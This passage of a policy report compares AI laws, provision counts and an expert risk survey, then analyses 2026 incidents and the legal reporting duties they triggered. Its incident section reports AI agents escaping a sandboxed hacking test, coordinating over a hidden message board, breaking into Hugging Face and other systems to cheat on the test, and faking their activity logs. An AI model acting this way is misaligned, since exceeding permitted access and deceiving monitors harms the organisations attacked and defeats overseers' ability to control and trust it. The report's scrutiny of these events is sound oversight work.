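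More competition can also make other risks worse. If regulators divided one cautious developer into three, each might release models sooner to stay ahead of the others. And competition law can discourage safety measures. If the three leading developers agreed to delay their next models until they had better tests, authorities might treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict output. EU law allows some agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition, but the developers would have to judge for themselves whether theirs qualified.

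The argument for relying on competition law alone is convincing for most questions about prices and market shares, but even there the EU decided to supplement it with the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The European Commission concluded in its review that achieving the DMA's results case by case would have taken much longer and cost more, if it had been possible at all. The Commission was assessing its own law, but the American search case supports its conclusion, since it took four years to reach a verdict.

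The argument is much weaker for political power. When Senator John Sherman promoted his bill in 1890, he compared monopolists to kings, but modern American courts mainly consider effects on competition and consumers. A chief executive who gave his company's model a secret loyalty might not raise prices or exclude rivals. A narrower rule could prohibit secret loyalties and require independent tests for them, just as existing rules require developers to assess whether their models could help with biological weapons. Such a rule would not require an AI regulator to decide how large a company may become.

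## What counts of legal documents and expert surveys show

The laws described so far are among the best known on the four risks, so they may not be typical. Governments have also published hundreds of AI strategies, guidelines and bills, many of which mention serious risks. Researchers have used counts to study what these documents contain, and a survey has asked experts which risks they consider most severe. Comparing the counts with the survey would be useful, but the counts leave out some of the most important laws.

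### What each count includes

The largest count is the AI Governance Map of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which covers more than 1,000 documents. They come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, a database run by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The April 2026 edition of the map uses AGORA's contents as of 23 March. A language model classifies each document by which of 24 risks it covers and by the industries, organisations and stages of AI development it deals with.

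For an earlier pilot with about 950 documents, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model made a kind of mistake in one document out of twenty, a random sample of only six would miss it about 74 percent of the time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative checks some of the results by hand and is still validating them systematically. It describes the patterns in its data as "indicative".

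A model could easily overstate what a document covers. For example, it might record that a bill covers biological weapons because the opening paragraph mentions them, even though the bill only sets up a committee to study AI and requires nothing of any developer.

The counts depend at least as much on which documents are included as on how they are read. Most of the documents on the map come from the United States, and AGORA collects bills as well as enacted laws. It includes only documents that directly and substantively address AI, so it leaves out the Sherman Act and the American statute that punishes making a biological weapon with life in prison. A low count for a risk in AGORA means lawmakers have written little about it in connection with AI, but the conduct involved may still be illegal under an older law.

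Schwab and colleagues counted individual provisions instead of whole documents. Their five researchers examined 101 documents from twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, India and Kenya. They left out the United States and China to focus on places that have to govern models built elsewhere. They looked for four kinds of provision: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting of serious incidents. They found 382 provisions and also recorded 205 cases in which a complete search for one of the four kinds found nothing.

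A language model helped find and classify most of these provisions too, but a researcher checked every entry against the original text. This should make the results more accurate than the MIT map's, though they cover about a tenth as many documents. Outsiders cannot easily check the counts for each risk, because the researchers published their lists of documents and definitions but share the individual provisions only on request.

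This study included only documents that define general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or that contain a provision on the particular risks of such systems. Ordinary biosecurity and competition laws do not qualify. The researchers also excluded defence and national security, because many of the relevant rules are secret and any count would be incomplete. Their figures therefore don't cover intelligence services, which the EU AI Act also exempts. They took some of their categories from that Act and acknowledge that this partly explains why the EU covers the categories best.

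### Which risks the documents mention

CSET reports that documents in the pilot version of the map most often covered governance failure, security weaknesses in AI systems, and lack of transparency. They least often covered the welfare and rights of AI systems, risks from several AI systems interacting, and the devaluation of human effort. None of the four risks compared here appears in either group, although interacting agents are one way people might lose control.

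"Governance failure" probably ranks first because almost any document that creates an AI office or an advisory board does something about poor governance. Its rank is weak evidence that lawmakers consider it the most serious risk.

Schwab and colleagues give figures for several of the four risks. They recorded which risks each risk-assessment provision names:

| Risk named | Risk-assessment provisions |
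|---|---|
| General risks that cut across fields | 29 |
| Fundamental rights | 21 |
| Cyberattacks and cybersecurity | 21 |
| Democracy and manipulation of society | 15 |
| CBRN | 11 |
| Loss of control | 11 |
| Concentration of power | 5 |

One provision can name several risks, so the figures overlap. The study has no separate category for surveillance, which would mostly fall under fundamental rights or data privacy. The 21 provisions on fundamental rights also deal with discrimination and many other issues, so they give only a rough idea of how often governments require anyone to assess surveillance.

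The gap between weapons and concentration of power is partly a result of the method. A provision on CBRN uplift or loss of control was enough to bring a document into the study, even if the rest of it dealt with AI in general. A provision on risks from market structure, such as dependence on a few suppliers, counted only if the risk could seriously damage a sector of the economy and came from general-purpose AI itself, and if the provision told a specific body to assess the risk or keep it under review. The researchers therefore searched hardest for weapons and loss of control, and they still found only eleven provisions on each.

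Many of those provisions come from the EU. Five of the eleven on CBRN are in EU documents and apply before a model's release. A sixth, in Singapore's testing framework, is voluntary, and three more give the task to public authorities. Loss of control is similar, with five EU provisions that apply before release and four that give the task to public authorities. The EU AI Act and its code of practice can both be counted for the same duty, so eleven provisions do not represent eleven separate decisions to address the risk.

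Two provisions on market structure come from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which promised in 2024 to monitor partnerships in the market for AI models. They don't bind any company, and they are the only risk-assessment provisions in the study that assign the assessment to a competition authority, although competition law is the main body of law on corporate power.

Requiring a risk assessment achieves little if nobody else sees the result. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions require anyone to send the assessment to an authority, and 65 percent expressly do not. Under the latter, a developer could conclude that its model would help people make a nerve agent and not have to tell anyone.

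### Which risks they prohibit

Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions. Ninety prohibit a use of AI, 24 prohibit an AI system from having a certain capability, and 13 prohibit a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are binding (roughly 45), compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities (about five).

Twelve of the prohibitions concern surveillance, at least eight of them from Article 5 of the EU AI Act. By a stricter count, only six of the original bans in Article 5 concern surveillance, so the researchers must have divided the text differently or used a broader definition. Either way, these bans are the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the study.

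Only one of the twenty jurisdictions has a prohibition that concerns CBRN, which suggests that hardly any of them prohibit a developer from releasing a model that gives serious help with biological weapons. The other nineteen do not necessarily allow people to make such weapons with AI, because making them is already a crime in most countries and the study excludes laws that do not mention AI.

There are more prohibitions on loss of control, which is surprising for a risk that no older law deals with. The study gives no exact total, but it reports that loss of control accounts for more than half of the prohibitions on the most severe dangers, a group that also includes CBRN. It also reports that nearly three quarters of the prohibitions on loss of control come from the United Arab Emirates.

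The Emirati documents are mainly statements of ethics. They state, for example, that AI systems should not autonomously hurt or deceive humans. The researchers count this as a prohibition because it rules out a type of behaviour, but a company that ignored the ethics principles would face no legal penalty under them. Only two Emirati provisions of any kind are binding, and both are in the data protection rules of a financial free zone in Dubai.

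Loss of control probably attracts this kind of statement because there is so little existing law on it. A government that wants to take a position has no criminal offence to extend and no regulator already in charge, and a set of principles is the quickest thing to write. A binding ban would be much harder, because a developer that faced a fine would need to know exactly what was forbidden. The documents do not agree on this:

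- The Emirati principles forbid AI systems to hurt or deceive people autonomously.
- The assessment framework in New South Wales, which applies to government agencies, asks for limits on self-replication and for switches that can stop a system immediately.
- India's guidelines say that a human should approve critical actions.
- The EU's code of practice commits developers not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

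An agent that copied itself to a second server without hurting or deceiving anyone would violate the limits in New South Wales but not the Emirati principles. None of the 127 prohibitions, on any subject, specifies a capability level at which it takes effect.

Schwab and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to earlier law. Prohibitions are common where criminal or online safety law already covered the conduct and lawmakers only had to add the AI version. This fits child sexual abuse material and manipulation, but CBRN weapons seem to contradict it, since biological weapons have long been illegal. The older weapons bans probably needed no amendment, because a pathogen is illegal whether or not a chatbot helped to make it. A law against sexual images of real children, by contrast, might not cover artificial ones.

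Strict wording does not guarantee enforcement. Of the 39 absolute bans, which allow no exceptions, 27 include no way to detect a breach. Many are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on someone complaining. Conditional bans more often fall under a regulator that already inspects companies. Of all 127 prohibitions, 56 percent include no way to detect a breach.

### Why mentions and binding duties give different answers

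Britain and South Korea show how much depends on what one counts. These figures from Schwab and colleagues describe the law at the end of July 2026:

| | Britain | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 16 | 5 |
| Provisions | 44 | 16 |
| Binding provisions | 12 | 8 |
| Binding duties on developers of general-purpose models | None | To assess risks and evaluate models |

Britain has almost three times as many provisions as South Korea and names more kinds of risk than any other jurisdiction outside the EU. Its documents often mention biological weapons and loss of control, while South Korea's AI law mentions neither.

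The order reverses if one counts binding duties on developers. All twelve of Britain's binding provisions are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none applies to the developer of a general-purpose model. The British documents that discuss catastrophic risks only make recommendations or describe what the government will monitor. South Korea's law requires developers above its computing threshold to assess and reduce risks in general. That duty would apply if a developer's model could help someone make a weapon, even though the law never mentions weapons.

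Neither count shows which country is safer. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for these dangers, but it relies on companies to submit them and cannot make a company change a model. A count of binding duties leaves out this work. South Korea's binding duties are weaker than they sound, because the fines are negligible for a large developer.

Of the 382 provisions across all twenty jurisdictions, 85 (22 percent) are binding. The EU has 26 and Brazil has 18, more than half of the binding total, while ten jurisdictions have none. A provision's wording does not reliably show whether it is binding. Most of the 94 provisions in which someone "must" do something are in documents that create no enforceable duty. This is a particular problem for automated counts, because a bill and a statute can contain the same sentence.

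Some researchers combine mentions and enforcement in one score. In April 2026 one author scored 21 well-known documents on 29 risks, giving 0 if a document did not address the risk, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. The author also grouped the risks into eight areas, and only 2 percent of the document-area pairs scored 3.

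These scores are one person's judgement, and the average is hard to interpret. A perfect law on biological weapons would score 3 on that risk, but if it ignored the other 28, its average would be about 0.1. A low average can therefore mean that laws are weak or that they are specialised. A company's promises can also score higher than a law. Anthropic's own safety policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act, although Anthropic can rewrite its policy whenever it likes. The finding that enforcement is rare is more convincing than the average, because the provision-by-provision count gave much the same result.

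### What 272 experts consider most severe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the same list of 24 risks as the MIT map, and several researchers worked on both. In principle, the shared list lets readers directly compare what experts fear with what documents cover, but a poorly defined category would distort both sets of results.

The 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered in three rounds, from September to November 2025. Each rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For every risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a lasting authoritarian takeover. Between rounds, they could read other experts' anonymous reasons and revise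 their ratings.

They did this for two possible futures. In one, governments and companies carry on as they are. In the other, they take pragmatic and cost-effective steps to reduce the risks.

The average severity of a risk can hide large differences in the chance of catastrophe. Suppose one expert gives the five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 percent:

(1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.15) + (3 × 0.30) + (4 × 0.30) + (5 × 0.20) = 3.45

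Another expert who gives 5, 5, 35, 50 and 5 percent also gets an average of 3.45, but thinks a catastrophe is only a quarter as likely. This happened to some extent in the real results. False information had an average severity of 3.44 and weapons and cyberattacks 3.49, but the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 12.8 percent for the first and 21 percent for the second. For comparing catastrophic risks, the second kind of figure is more useful:

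| Survey category | Closest of the four risks | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with pragmatic steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Biological weapons and loss of control | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Biological weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | Loss of control | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

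The order of these categories means little because their margins of error overlap, running from about 15 to 28 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and from about 12 to 25 percent for power centralisation. It is safer to conclude that the experts considered both among the most severe risks. The other two in the top five for average severity were false information and competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers or countries release unsafe systems to get ahead.

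State surveillance has no rank, because the list puts it in the same category as large-scale disinformation and political influence. The other matches are imperfect too. An expert worried about malware but not pathogens would still rate the category of weapons and cyberattacks highly. Power centralisation includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert worried about inequality might rate it highly without expecting a coup.

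All the experts, whatever their field, also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 percent and the category that contains surveillance with 22.1 percent. The experts did not agree on a single greatest danger, since even the leading risk received only about twice the 12.5 percent that random choices would have given it.

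The probabilities deserve some scepticism. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks if nothing changes. Many of them had volunteered, and people who specialise in a risk tend to worry about it. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, though at least one tournament's question was about a much larger disaster, the deaths of 800 million people. The study recommends treating the numbers as a summary of what experts believe. They are better for comparing risks than for predicting how often a catastrophe will happen.

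### Whether the law follows the experts' priorities

Expert concern and legal coverage differ most clearly on concentration of power. The experts rated this risk close to that of weapons, and they put its chance of causing a catastrophe above 10 percent even if pragmatic steps are taken. One expert reasoned that the companies and states that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it, so their advantage reinforces itself. Yet only five risk-assessment provisions across twenty jurisdictions mention this risk. Competition law, which the count leaves out, covers part of the risk in markets but very little of the risk to political power.

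The count overstates the gap for biological weapons because it leaves out older criminal and biosecurity laws. There is still a gap in the rules for developers, since the study found almost no binding duty outside the EU to test what users can learn from a model.

No older law deals specifically with loss of control, so the count is more accurate for that risk. But the study leaves out California, New York and Illinois, whose laws apply to many of the leading developers. It therefore shows how little most other countries require, but it cannot be used to judge the world as a whole.

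Surveillance has the most binding prohibitions, but this survey cannot show whether lawmakers have given it too much attention. The survey did not rank surveillance separately, and the survey's scale may suit sudden disasters better than slow ones. The researchers acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster than a gradual change in society. A government that monitors its critics a little more closely each year might never produce an event that experts would rate as a catastrophe by 2030.

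The experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable but gave them much less responsibility. One expert compared AI to social media, where individuals share false stories but the platform is the best place to intervene.

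Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI across twenty jurisdictions, of which 43 apply to the organisations that use a system and 40 to those that provide it. Only six of the 136 are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU AI Act and the other is in South Korea's law. Schwab and colleagues overlook the South Korean provision in their abstract, where they write that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty.

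These countries may have a practical reason for this, since none of them hosts a leading developer. Kenya or Chile would struggle to make an American company test its model, but either can set rules for its own banks and ministries. Schwab and colleagues see this approach as a deliberate choice, not a failed attempt to regulate developers. It still leaves these countries reliant on companies' promises and on the few governments that bind developers.

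Lawmakers could not decide how to divide their time from a ranking of risks alone, even a perfect one. They would also need to know which measures would work and what they would cost, which the survey did not ask. A moderate risk that a cheap rule could remove might deserve a law before a severe one that no rule would affect. In the second scenario, which assumed pragmatic steps, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell from about 17 to 7 percent for competitive dynamics, but only from 18 to 11 percent for power centralisation. That might mean concentrated power is harder to prevent. But the survey did not specify the steps, and an expert who pictured better safety testing would have had little reason to expect it to stop a monopoly or a coup.

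## What enforcement and the incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents were the first serious test of the reporting duties in California's and the EU's AI laws. Both laws mostly require a report only after harm, and no injuries are known. No court has ruled on how the laws apply to these incidents, and officials have made only a few statements, so what the companies had to report is largely a matter of interpretation.

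### Three incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their abilities accurately, and it ran them on isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mainly to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they took passwords and other credentials and a limited amount of private data.

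The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. The company linked its agents to the attack the next day, told Hugging Face, and made its involvement public on 21 July.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis in late August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board that let them work together, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening.

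Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during its own tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April and that Anthropic had misconfigured them. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

In the third case, an OpenAI agent gained access in June to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until 10 September, at least ten weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), from a blog that tracks such cases, counts it among the incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

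The most natural reading of the two laws and the EU's code of practice gives these results:

| Reportable event | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: harm from a catastrophic risk | No | No | No |
| SB 53: loss of control causing death or injury | No known injury | No known injury | No known injury |
| SB 53: tampering with or theft of model weights causing death or injury | No known injury | No known injury | No known injury |
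| SB 53: deceiving the developer | Arguably | Probably not | Unclear |
| EU AI Act: death or serious harm to health | None known | None known | None known |
| EU AI Act: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No | None known | None known |
| EU AI Act: breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Possibly, if the data included personal data | Possibly, for the same reason | Probably not, as the data would be Australian |
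| EU AI Act: serious harm to property or the environment | Arguably | Arguably | None known |
| EU code of practice: serious cybersecurity breach | Yes | Probably | Probably |

### Whether California required a report

Three of SB 53's four incident categories require serious harm, so whether the Hugging Face break-in is reportable depends on the fourth, deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This category is easy to overlook, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists only the other three.

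The state decided that OpenAI did not have to report the hack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two explanations: the incident caused no injury or catastrophe, and SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

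The second explanation is doubtful because OpenAI's test measured hacking and was not designed to provoke deception. The agents also started using forbidden channels during training in May, before the test began.

There is also evidence of deception. Mission Local, citing the METR and Redwood analysis, reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a clear way to deceive whoever is monitoring them. The analysis came out on 26 August, more than two weeks after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about the logs when he spoke.

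The remaining condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is harder to assess. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at a software company falls far below the law's thresholds for a catastrophe. But it has called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, evidence that capable agents can bypass technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. That description makes it difficult for OpenAI to argue that the incident revealed no increase in catastrophic risk. On balance, the law's text seems to favour requiring a report, although the agency that receives such reports disagreed.

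If OpenAI was required to report, it had 15 days from discovery to notify the Office of Emergency Services. The deadline was 4 August if counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. The deadline was 10 September if OpenAI learned about the faked logs only from the analysis published on 26 August. The 24-hour rule did not apply because nobody was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

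Anthropic probably did not have to report its three breaches. If the models simply used internet access that a badly configured test had left open, they broke into the three organisations without deceiving Anthropic. No public information suggests that the agent in the Medicare case deceived OpenAI either, but too little is known about the case to be sure.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, which fits the break-in well. But the behaviour also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument under the older bill.

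New York's shorter deadline would not have helped. From 2027, the RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the final version adopts California's definition of that term. A developer that concludes it has nothing to report in California will therefore reach the same conclusion in New York.

### Whether the EU required a report

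The EU's code of practice most clearly covers these incidents. It treats cyberattacks involving a signatory's model as serious cybersecurity breaches, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories have five days from learning of their model's involvement to send the AI Office a first report. The first report on the Hugging Face incident was therefore due by 25 July. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches on 30 July, so its first report was due no later than 4 August.

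The AI Act itself is less clear, because its definition of a serious incident depends on particular kinds of harm. Stolen credentials and the cost of rebuilding servers might amount to serious harm to property. If the agents obtained the personal data of people in the EU, the break-in might also have infringed EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The Act requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline for developers of general-purpose models. A court could surely still find a delay of three months undue, so Schwab and colleagues go too far in arguing that without a stated period there is no point at which anyone can breach the duty. But a deadline would make a breach much easier to prove.

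Some lawyers argue that the Act did not apply because OpenAI was still testing its models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this happened with Hugging Face.

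This is a sensible policy, but it is not obvious from the text. The Act defines real-world testing as something a developer sets up to gather data, which does not describe an accidental escape. The Commission has a stronger argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, because the exclusion covers only testing before a model goes on the market, and this model was apparently already available to customers. An internal research model did most of the damage, but OpenAI's account also describes agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol copying private data.

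In the Medicare case, the code's five-day reporting deadline would have started when OpenAI learned what its agent had done, which might have been in June or months later. The code does not limit reportable cyberattacks to those on European targets, but the report would have gone to EU regulators in Brussels rather than to the people in Canberra who needed it.

If a developer's model breaks into an organisation's systems, neither California's law nor the EU's reporting rule requires the developer to tell that organisation. Australia's data breach law puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, which may not know about the intrusion. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents in twenty jurisdictions. Only six set a deadline, all of them in the EU, India or Brazil.

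All these deadlines also favour developers that fail to notice incidents. OpenAI's alarm came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. With worse monitoring, it would have had longer to report the attack, and a company that never discovered the attack would never have had to report it.

### What the companies reported

OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents to the AI Office, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. She told journalists in Lisbon that the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She did not say which incidents the companies had reported or when, so it is unclear whether they met the deadlines.

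There is even less evidence from California. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but that does not establish that it filed a report under SB 53, and the law keeps such reports confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Even if the first anonymised totals, due in January 2027, show zero incidents for 2026, incidents may still have occurred.

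The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was purely internal, so OpenAI might have mentioned it in one of the regular summaries on internal models that it sends to the state. But these summaries describe the developer's own risk assessment, and OpenAI's leaders had not yet understood the warning signs from May.

Most of what the public knows comes from the companies. OpenAI chose to invite METR and Redwood to investigate, and it set the terms. According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had handled the incident. They could study the period from 26 June to 13 July, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude late May, when a team at OpenAI first saw something wrong, and most of the company's response. The analysis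 is good evidence of what the agents did but not of whether OpenAI was negligent.

Other cases emerged gradually. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unauthorised actions when it checked ten of its own evaluation runs. A developer that has disclosed nothing may not have looked as hard, so the known cases cannot show which company's models are safest.

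### Near misses and linked incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, had identified several of these weaknesses before the summer. They compared SB 53 with the EU AI Act as the law stood in April 2026 and found that SB 53's deception category was the only trigger in either law that clearly worked without confirmed harm. (They describe the category on stolen model weights as also covering property damage, but the statute mentions only death and bodily injury.)

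Gomez and colleagues contrast this with the International Health Regulations, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox whether or not the disease has spread. They would treat an AI event the same way if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but cannot see what the thief does with them.

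The other main gap is that neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act has a procedure for linking small incidents with a common cause. EU financial regulation, by contrast, requires banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause and judge their severity as a whole. If AI developers had to do this, Anthropic would have assessed its three breaches as one event, and OpenAI would have had to consider whether the incidents involving Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the German website had a common cause.

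Nobody else is well placed to make that connection. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that incident reports in the EU go to different bodies, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them. Virkkunen's complaint that she lacked an overall picture therefore reflects the design of the system as much as the companies' reports.

Gomez and colleagues also found no binding duty in any AI law to report near misses. Such a duty might have helped at OpenAI in late May, when agents had reached the internet without permission but no one outside the company was known to have been harmed. The attack on Hugging Face was still more than six weeks away. Reporting the problem would have forced someone senior to decide how serious it was. The duty might still not have prevented the attack, because the team that saw the problem would have had to recognise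 it as a near miss.

To test their proposal, the researchers applied eight criteria to ten cases, most of them real incidents from recent years. Five cases called for an international response, two for an alert and three for no action. One of the three was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, which the police stopped. It did not meet the criteria because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Requiring that confirmation is a weakness in a system meant to catch near misses with weapons, since investigators may need months to find out what a suspect asked a chatbot.

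The criteria would probably have worked better for Hugging Face, because loss of developer control triggers an immediate response whether or not harm has occurred. But ten cases are a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that other people might have judged some of them differently. A broad duty to report near misses could also overwhelm a small agency with reports of trivial events. Aviation authorities handle many near-miss reports, but they have had decades to learn which ones matter.

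Even a good rule for incidents would miss harm that doesn't occur as distinct incidents. Gomez and colleagues call such harm a "standing condition" and give psychological harm from chatbots as an example. They suggest setting a normal level for the harm and requiring a report when it rises above that level. Surveillance and concentrated power pose the same problem because they also tend to grow gradually.

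### Enforcement in the EU

The Commission moved fairly quickly after it gained power over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, sending its first formal requests for information before the end of that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.

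The Commission asked some of the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent a separate set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The requests are legally binding, and under Article 101 the Commission can fine a company that ignores one or gives a misleading answer. It can also run its own tests on a model if the answers are inadequate.

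On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said the AI Act obliges developers to have outside experts test very capable models. But the detailed duty is in the code of practice, so it would be harder to enforce against a developer that had not signed it.

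The Commission might open a formal investigation in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and relayed in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then not need to show that they met the narrow definition of a serious incident, because a developer can breach the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks even if nothing reportable happens.

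Timing could still be an obstacle, because OpenAI's duties applied in July but the Commission could not fine it until August. The company could reasonably argue that it should not be fined for conduct before that date, though the argument would be weaker if it had failed to correct the problem afterwards. The Commission also has political reasons for caution, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

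### Enforcement in the United States

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena compels a company to hand over information but does not mean it has broken the law. The announcement refers to developers' legal responsibility not to carry out or enable cyberattacks but does not mention SB 53. Bonta may therefore rely on older laws, especially since another state agency has decided that the incident was not reportable.

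SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework may be easier to enforce. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, publicly accused OpenAI of breaching this duty by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required additional safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI denied any breach, saying those safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. The dispute was over the wording of OpenAI's own framework, and ambiguous wording gives a company an obvious defence.

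The Attorney General does not seem to have brought any case under SB 53 by December 2026. The law had been in force for less than a year, and a complicated investigation can easily take longer, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about how strictly the state will enforce it.

Officials elsewhere have used general law. Florida has no frontier-model law, but its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would restrict OpenAI far more than anything in SB 53. But Uthmeier must first persuade a judge that existing law allows it, whereas the European Commission has an explicit power to restrict a model.

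The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating OpenAI and other developers. An FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, and Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, later mentioned reports that it was likely to escalate. The FTC enforces a 1914 law against unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could act if a developer had misled customers about its safeguards. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of that law, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it.

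### Export controls on a model

Export controls can affect a developer much faster than these investigations can. In June 2026, a US export-control restriction reportedly halted access to two Anthropic models until 1 July. The government can issue such an order before any incident occurs.

The power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which was written for goods and technology in general. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before exporting a sensitive item, and it can do this by writing to that company without first publishing a rule. It did this to Nvidia in 2022 to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export, so a restriction can affect a company's own staff. Deliberate violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

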